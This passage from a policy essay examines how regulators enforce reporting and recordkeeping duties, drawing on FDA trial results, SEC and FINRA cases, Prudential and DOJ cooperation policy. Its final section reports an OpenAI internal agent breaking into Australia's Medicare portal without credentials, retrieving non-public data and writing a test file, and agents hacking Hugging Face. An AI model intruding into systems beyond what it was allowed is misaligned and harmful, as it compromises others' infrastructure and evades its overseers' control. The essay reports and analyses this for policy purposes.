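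The law allows a fine of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, and the government can also withhold research grants. According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties, the agency first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor then has another 30 days to comply. A sponsor can ignore the deadline, wait for both letters, post its results within that time and owe no daily fine. NHTSA, by contrast, can count the days from the missed deadline.

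For their 2020 *Lancet* paper, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre wrote software to check the whole registry. In September 2019 the registry contained 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new rule. Sponsors had posted results for 40.9 percent of them by the deadline and for 63.8 percent by the time of the check. Half the trials had results within about two months of the deadline, so many of the breaches were short. But 1,523 still had no results, and the on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018.

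Compliance varied widely between sponsors. The odds of reporting on time were about three times higher for companies than for universities and other sponsors outside government, and about 12 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4 percent reported on time. There were no fines, so fear of them cannot explain these differences. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experienced sponsors have better internal procedures. If so, a small AI developer may miss deadlines because nobody there has the job of meeting them.

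Later figures are a little better:

| Date | Covered trials with no results | Pre-notices so far | Formal notices so far | Fines so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 36 percent | Not public at the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | More than 30 percent | 58 (April) | 3 (August) | 0 |
| Spring 2026 | 29.6 percent | 232 | 8 | 0 |

The 2021 figures come from *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021), and the count of letters up to April 2026 comes from FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The 29.6 percent is the FDA's own estimate. It is hard to compare with the others because the agency did not say which period it had examined. The agency also gave no on-time rate. Results are late even for successful drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763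 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average.

The trial-results duty easily passes Curl and Rozenshtein's test of observable compliance. The deadline is calculated from a date the sponsor enters, anyone can see when results are missing, and DeVito and colleagues set up a website that names every overdue trial. In the reporting model above, authorities who discover a failure to report collect the process penalty C. For trial results, discovery is almost certain, but the penalty depends on whether the FDA decides to act.

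In 2019, the FDA could fine a sponsor up to $12,103 for each day its trial results were overdue, or $4.4 million for a full year. If the agency pursued eight out of 3,000 overdue trials, the expected fine would be less than $12,000, about the maximum for a single day. The real figure is lower because none of the eight sponsors that received formal notices had paid anything. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. That is best treated as an upper limit, since most sponsors would probably have posted their results as soon as the first letter arrived.

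### Letters worked, but the FDA sent few of them

Ramachandran and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain every pre-notice that the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. Fifty-seven of them concerned missing results. By August 2021 more than 90 percent of the recipients had posted the missing results, typically about three weeks after the letter. The first three sponsors to receive a formal notice had ignored a pre-notice, and all three then posted their results within a month.

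There was no control group, and some of these sponsors might have posted anyway. But they had all already missed the deadline, so the letters probably account for much of the change. It is less certain that letters would work as well on AI developers. A sponsor already has its trial data and usually loses little by posting them, so R, the cost of reporting, is low. A developer that reports a dangerous fault may face repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and a letter would not reduce those losses.

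In 2023, a campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notice letters a year. The FDA (2024) agreed that pre-notices were "very effective" but refused. In its reply, it was unusually frank about why an agency with clear powers might not use them.

The FDA's first reason was limited staff, since the people who check trial results also review inspection reports. The agency puts its resources where it expects the most benefit to public health, and it considered trials of approved drugs less urgent because doctors can already read about those drugs on the label. Its second reason was that identifying violations took more work than it appeared to. The FDA wrote that no algorithm could reliably identify which trials the law covers, so employees had to check confidential documents by hand. DeVito and colleagues had avoided this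 problem by excluding trials when public data could not show whether the law covered them, and they still found 2,487 breaches.

Fines would take even more work. The agency would have to assemble evidence, choose witnesses and prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative judge. The sponsor could appeal to a review board and then to a federal court. With a process penalty, the regulator doesn't have to prove that the violation caused harm, but here it would still need a hearing to collect a sum that may be trivial to a large company. The FDA also noted that courts let the agency decide whether to enforce, so UAEM could not force it to act.

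The agency's defense of its record was weaker. It reported that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations, but companies that expect an inspection have a good reason to post their results first. Two years later, the FDA's own analysis found that results were missing for almost three in ten covered trials.

Enforcement was weaker still because the FDA shared responsibility with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The NIH runs the registry, keeps a list of apparent violations and can withhold grants from violators, but Ramachandran and colleagues found that it had historically declined to act on its own. The NIH also sponsors trials itself, and many of those had no reported results, yet none of the pre-notices the researchers obtained went to a federal agency. Congress gave neither the FDA nor the NIH new money for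 this work.

The number of pre-notices did grow. UAEM counted 131 on the public list that the FDA opened in December 2023, so the agency sent about 100 more by April 2026, or 40 to 50 a year. At that rate it would need at least 60 years to write to the sponsors of 3,000 trials. On March 30, 2026, it tried a less laborious method and sent informal reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, together responsible for more than 3,000 trials. This suggests that the earlier bottleneck was the legal checking, not the writing of letters. It is not yet known whether a bulk reminder works as well as a letter about one particular trial. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

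The FDA often approves a product on condition that the company study its safety or efficacy afterward. Companies have neglected this duty as well as the duty to report trial results. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of these studies were behind schedule or overdue.

### Late reports of deaths and injuries

Two large studies of side-effect reports only partly support the argument that a late trial summary does little immediate damage and that companies take more care when patients have been hurt. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic published a study of drug makers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015, and Andrews (2015) describes their results in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) studied device makers in *Late adverse event reporting from medical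 device manufacturers*, published in the *BMJ*.

| | Drug makers | Device makers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports examined | 1.6 million, from 2004 to mid-2014 | 4.4 million, from September 2019 to December 2022 |
| Deadline | 15 days for serious and unexpected reactions | 30 days for most deaths, injuries and malfunctions |
| Reports shown to be late | 10 percent | 13.5 percent |
| Late reports involving a death | More than 40,000 | 1,004 |
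| Share of death reports that were late | About 12 percent, against 10 percent of other reports | About 7 percent, against 14 percent of malfunction reports |

Drug makers took longer to report a reaction when the patient had died. The gap was small, but according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, it persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, and who had reported the reaction. Companies may have spent the extra time verifying the deaths, but the rules do not require this, because the FDA wants the raw report whether or not the drug was to blame. Verification also should not usually take more than 90 days, yet almost 6 percent of the death reports took that long, compared with about 4 percent of the others.

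In the device figures, by contrast, deaths were the least likely to be reported late. That comparison is unreliable because device reports often record a death as an injury or a malfunction. But according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those for the riskiest class of devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for the safest. About two thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when the FDA received them.

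BMJ Group's headline number of 1.2 million late reports is too high, because it includes 685,094 reports with a missing or invalid date, some of which may have been on time. The missing dates are also a problem, because a regulator cannot enforce a deadline that runs from the day a company learned of an event if the company can leave that day blank. Everhart suggested making the date compulsory, which would cost almost nothing and would work equally well on an AI incident form. A company could still enter a false date, and the FDA has accused drug makers of misstating when they received reports, but making a false statement is a more serious offense than reporting late.

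Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late device reports. This should make enforcement easier, because the FDA could address more than half the problem by investigating three companies. The late reports also tended to arrive in batches, according to AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Everhart thought the companies might have been holding back the information, though perhaps without bad intentions.

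Becton Dickinson, one of the companies with the most late reports, gave MedTech Dive a different explanation: the reports in the study came from a review of two million old service records, linked to an inspection in March 2020. If that is right, the company's total was high partly because it had searched its old records. A company that never did so would look compliant in the study, since researchers can measure only the reports that arrive. Fining companies for each late report would then discourage such reviews, as with the brewery that audited its own emissions, unless the regulator fined companies much less for reports they found themselves.

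Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters followed by enforcement, and a public list of repeat offenders. The FDA may have fewer people to do this, because it laid off about 180 employees of its device center in February 2025, though it later rehired some. Everhart expected the cuts to fall hardest on the staff who monitor products already on sale, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review new products.

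### More reports than the regulator can investigate

Reports filed on time are still useless if nobody acts on them. The FDA received 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. Chen (2026) counts 14.4 million from 2020 through 2025, an average of 2.4 million a year. If an employee spent five minutes on each, reading them would take 200,000 hours a year, the work of about 100 people. A large agency could afford that many, but if one report in a hundred required a week's investigation, it would need almost 500 more.

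Many reports also contain little to investigate. In the earlier period, the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37 percent of cases. In the later period, more than half of all reports concerned glucose monitors and insulin pumps, mostly from a few companies that file many reports. An unusual failure in some other device is easy to miss among them. Manufacturers must report an event within five working days if it calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The public database does not identify these urgent reports, so outsiders cannot check whether the FDA responded to them quickly.

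An AI regulator would need a similar fast track and someone on duty to watch it, because even a single notice can sit unread in an inbox, as one did in the case of OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal. Routine reports could go to a separate database, where software would group duplicates and staff would look for patterns.

For medical software, though, the FDA has so far had the opposite problem. Of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, only 215 concerned products that consist of software alone. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 AI-based devices to 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, and the vast majority of those came from two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose app. The other devices may be safe, or doctors who act on a wrong reading may never learn that the software was at fault. A regulator could investigate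 by comparing each company's number of reports with its number of users, and questioning the companies that report suspiciously little.

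## Banks and brokers: missing records, unanswered requests and credit for cooperation

Financial regulators punish breaches of process duties much more readily than the FDA punishes late trial results. Between December 2021 and January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, fined banks, brokers and fund managers more than $2 billion for failing to save their employees' messages. FINRA, a private body that supervises American brokers, can bar a broker from the industry for not answering a request for information. A British regulator fined the insurer Prudential for not telling it about a planned takeover, which later fell through. None of these regulators had to prove that a customer lost money. Critics, who now include the SEC's chairman, think this makes regulators too inclined to bring process cases.

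### Missing records: the sweep over private messages

US brokerage firms must keep copies of written communications about their business. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees of JPMorgan's brokerage arm often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 through November 2020, and the firm saved none of those messages. Employees did this openly, and managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the rule, used their own phones for business messages too.

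In December 2021 the firm admitted the facts and agreed to pay $125 million and hire a compliance consultant. The same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2021), which regulates futures and other derivatives, ordered JPMorgan to pay another $75 million for similar failures.

Failing to keep the messages was itself the violation, so the SEC did not need to know what they said. It justified the size of the penalty by the effect of the missing messages on its other investigations. During those three years the SEC had sent the firm subpoenas and voluntary requests in numerous investigations, and the firm had often answered without searching its employees' phones. JPMorgan acknowledged that SEC staff received some evidence late and some not at all. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, recalled that traders in the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 had also used unofficial channels.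 In the reporting model, lost messages lower q, the chance of proving harm, in every other case the regulator might bring against the firm.

The SEC then opened investigations of other firms and invited them to come forward. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reprints a statement in which the SEC later counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties. That averages about $24 million per action. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* describes one round of settlements in which the firms together paid $63.1 million and admitted the facts.

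Some of the objections came from inside the SEC, where Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from one case in September 2024. Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes their complaint that "it does not appear that firms have an achievable path to compliance". This is a serious problem for a strict duty, which is fair only if a careful company can comply. A bank can forbid its traders to use WhatsApp and have them promise in writing not to, but it can't read their private phones.

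The rule was also unclear about which messages a firm had to keep. It covers communications about a broker's "business as such", so a text that quotes a bond price surely counts, but a text telling a colleague that the client is running late may not. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argued in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* that the rules were written for formal documents and deliberately left out conversation. People now use text messages much as they once used the telephone, so on this view the SEC was punishing firms for not recording small talk. Since firms usually settled, judges had few chances to rule on how far the rule went. The contested charge that Milbank describes survived a motion to dismiss, which means only that the SEC's allegations would amount to a violation if proved.

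### The SEC changes course

Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in 2025, told SIFMA's annual meeting that October that the sweep was "not the way a regulator should act", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025). In April 2026 an SEC statement described the cases as a misallocation of resources that had identified no direct harm to investors and produced no benefit for them. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Pans Texting Probe* (2026) reported that Atkins said in May that the sweep had found no fraud or market manipulation connected with the unsaved messages, and that the SEC had had the same problem with its own records.

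The SEC also planned to change its recordkeeping rules. Its agenda listed two proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). By early December the SEC had apparently issued neither.

Atkins's point about fraud is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can know whether the lost messages would have revealed any. But JPMorgan's admission implies that investigators eventually got some of the missing evidence. If the messages they read across dozens of firms were innocent, most employees were probably using WhatsApp for convenience. The fact that JPMorgan employees used it openly also suggests this.

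A better measure of a recordkeeping penalty is whether firms now keep their records. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits the sweep with boosting firms' efforts to comply, but it is unclear how long that will last. A bank deciding whether to renew its message-archiving software now has to guess what the next SEC chairman will think of the rule, and banks that spent little on compliance before 2025 may feel they were right. A law requiring AI developers to keep logs could run into the same problem if its enforcement depends on who runs the agency.

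### Unanswered requests: FINRA Rule 8210

Records are useful to an investigator only if the company hands them over. FINRA's *Key Statistics* describes the organization as a self-regulatory body that supervises its member brokerages under federal law. As a private body, FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, so it relies on its Rule 8210, which requires member firms and the people who work for them to produce documents and testify when asked. Anyone who refuses can be barred from the industry. A 2013 notice, quoted in Silver Law Group's *FINRA Bars Stockbrokers For Failing To Provide FINRA With Information January 2026* (2026), extends the rule to every aspect of the relationship between a firm and its brokers.

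Refusal to answer a FINRA request is about as easy to prove as any violation. FINRA has to show that it made the request, that the request reached the broker, and that the broker did not reply. It does not have to prove the suspected misconduct that prompted the inquiry.

Global Relay's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2025/5* (2025) lists two former representatives whom FINRA barred in the first week of February 2025 for allegedly refusing to testify. At that rate there would be about 100 such bars a year, although a single week is a poor basis for an estimate. FINRA's total disciplinary actions fell from more than 1,300 in 2015 to 552 in 2024 and 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Those totals cover all kinds of violations, so bars for refusing to testify may not have become rarer.

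The threat of a bar gives an honest broker a very strong reason to testify, since refusing would end his career and testifying would mean only an unpleasant day. It works less well on a broker who has been running a Ponzi scheme. His testimony would probably get him barred anyway, and prosecutors and defrauded clients could then use the transcript against him, so he is better off saying nothing. Silver Law Group, which represents investors, says that advisers who have broken the rules often give up their licenses rather than cooperate. FINRA removes such people from the industry with little effort, but it may never learn how many clients they cheated or whether their supervisors knew. The clients can cite the bar when they sue, but they still have to prove their losses.

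False answers are much harder to punish than silence. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions August 2025* (2025) describes the end of one such case, which began in 2014, judging by its number. FINRA found that a broker named Black had falsely testified that he had inspected four branch offices, and that he and his firm had supported this claim with fabricated documents. It barred him and fined the firm $73,000. In December 2023 the SEC, which hears appeals from FINRA, set aside both the findings and the sanctions and sent the case back. FINRA's own appeals council dismissed the charges in June 2025, after about a decade. FINRA had to prove what had happened at four offices years before, whereas it would have had to prove only that Black did not reply if he had ignored its request.

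An AI regulator could copy the rule but not the sanction, since engineers need no license to build a model. It would have to rely on fines or a power to restrict the company's product, as California did through Cruise's permit.

### Volunteering bad news: Prudential and Principle 11

A regulator may not know what to ask, so Britain's Principle 11 requires financial firms to volunteer information. A firm must deal with its regulators "in an open and co-operative way" and disclose anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to be told. The Financial Conduct Authority enforces the principle today. Its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), used it against Prudential in March 2013, days before the new agency took over.

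The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to The Prudential Assurance Company, the group's British insurance business, gives an almost day-by-day account of the case. In early 2010 Prudential was negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian arm of the American insurer AIG, for up to $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion by selling new shares to its shareholders, which would have been the largest such sale in British history. At a briefing on January 31, Prudential's directors agreed that a leak was the main danger to the deal and that the FSA was one possible source.

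Prudential's bank, Credit Suisse, advised it to approach the FSA by February 3, but Prudential considered the deal too uncertain to do so. It scheduled the approach for mid-February, then postponed it to February 24, February 26 and finally March 1, the day it expected to sign.

On February 12 Tidjane Thiam, Prudential's chief executive, and another director went to their annual strategy meeting with the FSA's supervisors. The supervisors asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital. The two men discussed Asia at length but never mentioned AIA. The same day, Prudential sent AIG a revised proposal with a specific price. By February 17 Prudential had told its largest shareholder about the deal. The FSA heard about it on the afternoon of February 27, after the media had reported it.

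The FSA fined the group £30 million and censured Thiam. Only £16 million of this was for breaching Principle 11. The FSA imposed the other £14 million in a separate *Final Notice* (2013) to the parent company, Prudential plc, under Listing Principle 6, a similar duty of openness for companies listed on the stock exchange.

AIG refused to accept a lower price, and Prudential withdrew in June 2010, before its shareholders had voted. The FSA did not have to show that Prudential's silence had cost anybody money. It found a significant risk that it would have made the wrong regulatory decision, and said it had been less able to help foreign regulators with their questions. Later events give this some support. Prudential was due to publish its prospectus on May 5, but by then it had not satisfied the FSA that the enlarged group would be financially strong enough, and the prospectus came out 13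 days late. The FSA thought it should have been told about the deal by February 11 at the latest, 16 days before it was. Earlier notice might have avoided the delay, although the problem was Prudential's capital as well as the lack of time.

Prudential mainly argued that nobody could know in advance what Principle 11 required. In its guidance, the FSA told firms to discuss a possible change of control at the "earliest opportunity" and, as a minimum, before concluding a formal agreement, which Prudential had not done. Prudential also argued that a penalty requires a clear rule, and that until late February AIG seemed more likely to sell AIA's shares on the stock market. The FSA replied that a duty covering all of a firm's dealings with its regulator has to be broad, and that the guidance only gave examples. It considered both the likelihood of a deal and the deal's possible effect on the financial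 system relevant. The FSA accepted that the company had not broken the principle deliberately or recklessly, but found that it should have known better. Prudential took the case to a tribunal and then withdrew, so no judge ruled on whether the principle was too vague.

The supervisors asked about Asia and new capital on the day of the revised bid, which makes the complaint about vagueness less persuasive. Prudential also argued in its defense that the FSA had shown little concern about not being told of an earlier bid for AIA, in 2009. The FSA answered that it had not learned the details until late 2011, and that in 2009 Prudential had told it there was no bid.

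The £16 million comes to £1 million for each day of delay, whereas NHTSA could fine Cruise at most about $28,000 a day for each violation. An open-ended duty can also cover events that no legislature thought to list, such as GM's redesigned ignition switch. But the regulator then has to argue about what a reasonable company would have understood, which is close to the argument about reasonable care that process duties are supposed to avoid. The FSA could make that argument partly because it was in continuous contact with the firms it supervised. Few AI developers have a supervisor who meets them every year to discuss strategy, so they would have less basis for judging what a regulator expects to hear.

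### What a company gets for cooperating

In 2001 the SEC explained why it had taken no action against Seaboard, a company whose employee had falsified a subsidiary's accounts. It said it considers whether a company policed itself before the misconduct came to light, reported it promptly, repaired the damage and disciplined those responsible, and cooperated with investigators. These *Seaboard criteria*, as lawyers call them, do not specify how much credit a company earns for meeting them.

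It is still hard to predict how much credit the SEC will give for cooperation. JD Supra's *Updates to the SEC Enforcement Manual* notes that the agency's 2026 manual expands its section on cooperation by companies and comments on self-reporting, remediation and timeliness. David Woodcock, who became head of enforcement in May 2026, has also stressed self-reporting, but Holland & Knight (2026) found it unclear whether a company that reported itself could expect the SEC to drop the case. The agency did reduce some penalties in fiscal year 2025. One example it cites was a process case against three brokerages that had filed deficient reports of suspicious transactions.

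Federal prosecutors are more exact. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice published a policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offenses, which have their own leniency program. Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026) sets out the reductions, which prosecutors normally take from the low end of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. If that range started at $100 million, a company could expect the following:

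| What the company did | Form of the case | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reported voluntarily, cooperated fully and put things right, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution | None |
| Cooperated fully and put things right, but its good-faith report did not count as voluntary or there were aggravating circumstances | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no outside monitor | $25 million to $50 million |
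| Did not report, but cooperated fully and put things right once investigators arrived | Prosecutors decide | $50 million or more |
| Did none of this | Prosecutors decide | $100 million or more |

A report counts as voluntary only if the Justice Department did not already know of the misconduct, no investigation or disclosure was imminent, and the company came forward reasonably soon after finding out. But if an employee complains to both the company and the department, the company can still avoid prosecution by reporting within 120 days. This gives managers a reason to act quickly on an internal complaint instead of hoping it goes no further.

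As in the FAA's voluntary disclosure program, the company must also have had no existing obligation to disclose the misconduct to the department. An AI law that required developers to report incidents to federal prosecutors could therefore disqualify those developers from the most generous treatment. A duty to report to another agency would not disqualify them by itself, but they would have to contact the prosecutors before that agency did.

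The discounts in the middle of the table may not persuade a company to come forward. Suppose a company that stays silent has a 25 percent chance of being caught, and can then reduce its fine to $50 million by cooperating. Its expected fine is $12.5 million. Reporting is clearly better for a company that qualifies for no prosecution. But a company with aggravating circumstances may pay $25 million to $50 million if it reports, so on the fine alone, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is at least 50 percent. Avoiding a monitor is also worth something, and prosecutors may waive the charges anyway, but the company can't count on a waiver.

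The severity of the harm is one of the aggravating circumstances. A company whose crime badly hurt people therefore has less to gain from reporting than one whose crime hurt nobody, even though the authorities need to hear from it more. The previous version of the policy, which the department's Criminal Division used from May 2025, gave companies in the second row a flat 75 percent off, which would have fixed the fine at $25 million. The new range lets prosecutors reward better cooperation, but a company deciding whether to report has to plan for the fact that it might pay twice as much.

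It will take time to see whether the policy changes behavior. A little over a week after publishing it, the department declined to prosecute a company that had reported its own foreign bribery, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. That company must have decided to report before the policy existed. The department will publish every such decision and explain how much credit each cooperating company received, so researchers will be able to compare penalties. The policy's effect on reporting will be harder to measure, because the published cases leave out companies that stayed silent and escaped detection.

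Even the comparison of penalties has a weakness, because a 50 percent discount means little if the starting figure is too high. In a settlement, the two sides often negotiate that figure as well as the discount. Guidant, for instance, agreed to a fine that prosecutors might have struggled to justify at trial.

### Do regulators choose the easy cases?

The case against process penalties in finance is that regulators use them to look busy. In its April 2026 statement, the SEC accused its former leaders of misusing resources "to pursue media headlines and run up numbers". It said that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. An agency that Congress and the press judge by its annual totals therefore has a reason to prefer violations that a firm can hardly deny. The penalties were large enough to distort those totals. The $2.3 billion from the message cases is well above the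 $1.3 billion in civil penalties that the SEC obtained for violations of every kind in fiscal year 2025, a figure that excludes an old Ponzi scheme and amounts covered by other courts' orders.

In *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), the fund industry's association, ICI, called the penalties "vastly disproportionate" to employees' texting on personal phones. SIFMA said the SEC had created a costly regime of strict liability. Both groups represent companies that would pay less under a weaker rule. But Radical Compliance, a blog for compliance officers, said in *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025) that Atkins's criticism of the sweep raised unsettling questions of its own about enforcement.

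The officials who ran the sweep had already answered this objection. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director in 2021, said that firms which fail to keep records "directly undermine our ability to protect investors". His deputy, Sanjay Wadhwa, said that JPMorgan's failures had hindered several investigations. On this argument, a recordkeeping case need not uncover fraud to be justified, because the duty to keep records exists to make later fraud cases possible. If regulators fined firms for missing records only after proving fraud, the firms with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to keep no records.

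That is a good argument for having the duty and enforcing it, but a weaker one for fines averaging $24 million when the regulator cannot say what the missing messages kept it from finding out. JPMorgan had left employees' phones out of its answers to subpoenas, so its penalty is easier to defend than a fine on a firm that investigators had never asked for messages.

A legislature could write this difference into the law by setting a modest fine for a missing record and a much larger one if an investigator had requested it. To tell which fine applies, the regulator would only have to compare its requests with the company's archive. The larger fine should also apply to missing records of any accident the company already knew about. Otherwise an AI developer that discovered a dangerous failure could get the smaller fine by destroying the logs before anybody asked for them.

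## OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal: late notice of a minor breach

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It took no patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor. But OpenAI had a written record of the intrusion by August 12 and did not tell the Australian government until September 10. Unlike the banks and brokers, it had no clear legal duty to report the breach. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

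### From the intrusion to the prime minister's office

The most detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes them. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, got in without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Some accounts date this June 18, which it still was in California.)

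OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion when it happened. After its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company searched billions of past training and evaluation runs and found the intrusion. Its security team had documented it by August 12.

Twenty-nine days later, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed the address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and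 a late email* (2026). The next day, in New York, Albanese announced the breach.

The government was therefore slow too, though less so than OpenAI. Services Australia has a 24-hour security center, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that nobody monitored overnight. A reporting law should name the office that receives notices and require it to be staffed at all hours.

### Why a minor breach caused so much anger

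Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, told reporters that the impact was "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that he called the delay "utterly unacceptable". He also said that the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its email that the model had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the model reached personal information.

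A penalty for harm would have had little basis, because no patient lost anything and Services Australia could have claimed little more than the cost of its staff's time.

The delay was potentially more harmful than the intrusion. The agent had found a weakness that other attackers could have used, and OpenAI knew about it for 29 days while the portal's owner did not. If a criminal had found the same weakness in late August, the consequences could have been much worse, even though OpenAI's conduct would have been the same. That is a good reason to penalize late notice whether or not it leads to harm.

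OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, and wrote that it "should have handled our response better". It had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In October it told a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

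OpenAI's reason for waiting is plausible but weak. After a month of investigation, it sent only a five-paragraph email, though it also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the portal's weakness itself. It could probably have done so in August from a rougher description.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for reporting the breach. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion, so in the reporting model above the chance of discovery was low and the process penalty was zero. A company that cared only about expected fines would have kept quiet. After reporting, OpenAI faced calls for its prosecution. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), policy experts thought the affair might also hurt AI companies'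 chances of getting new data centers approved in Australia. A large Sydney data center in which OpenAI is a partner was still waiting for approval.

Other developers could conclude from this that reporting an incident hurts a company, or, more usefully, that reporting it late does. Marles's remarks support the second lesson. California's suspension of Cruise's permit was similarly ambiguous. Marles also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned the incident when the two met earlier in September. If Altman knew of it by then, his silence resembles that of Prudential's directors at their meeting with the FSA.

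### When the clock should start

A disclosure deadline is of little use unless the law specifies when it starts running. The Straits Times mentions new Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and a rule for AI companies might use the same period. OpenAI's email would have been very late, somewhat late or on time, depending on when the 72 hours began.

| The 72 hours start when | Start | Notice due | Email of September 10 |
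|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion happens | June 19 | June 22 | 80 days late |
| The company discovers it | August 12 at the latest | August 15 | At least 26 days late |
| The company finishes its investigation | About September 10, on OpenAI's account | About September 13 | On time |
| The agency confirms the weakness | September 15 | September 18 | Early |

Counting the reporting deadline from the event is simple for the regulator, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The rule would also punish companies for reviewing their old runs. OpenAI learned of the June intrusion only through such a review, and each intrusion it found would already have been a violation on the day it found it. The next company would have good reason not to review its old runs, just as Coors may have regretted examining its emissions.

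Counting from confirmation has the opposite problem, because the company decides when it is sure. An AI developer could keep an investigation open for months, as GM did with the ignition switch.

Discovery is the best of these starting points, but it invites an argument about who has to know. The tabled documents date OpenAI's internal record only as "by" August 12, so an engineer may have seen the signs days or weeks earlier. NHTSA's stricter rule for crash reports starts the clock when a company receives any information. Here, as in Tesla's case, that rule would raise the question of whether a company has received information that is sitting in its own logs. If so, OpenAI's clock started on June 19, and the rule has the same effect as counting from the event.

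A discovery clock also doesn't cover the 54 days before August 12, and a company that never examined its logs would never owe a notice. A separate duty could cover this gap, for example by requiring developers to search the records of any agent with internet access within a month of each run. A company would breach that duty by failing to search, but if it searched and found an old intrusion, it would have 72 hours to report it and face no penalty for the time before. With billions of runs, the search would have to be automated and would miss some intrusions, so the law should require a reasonable search without requiring that it find everything.

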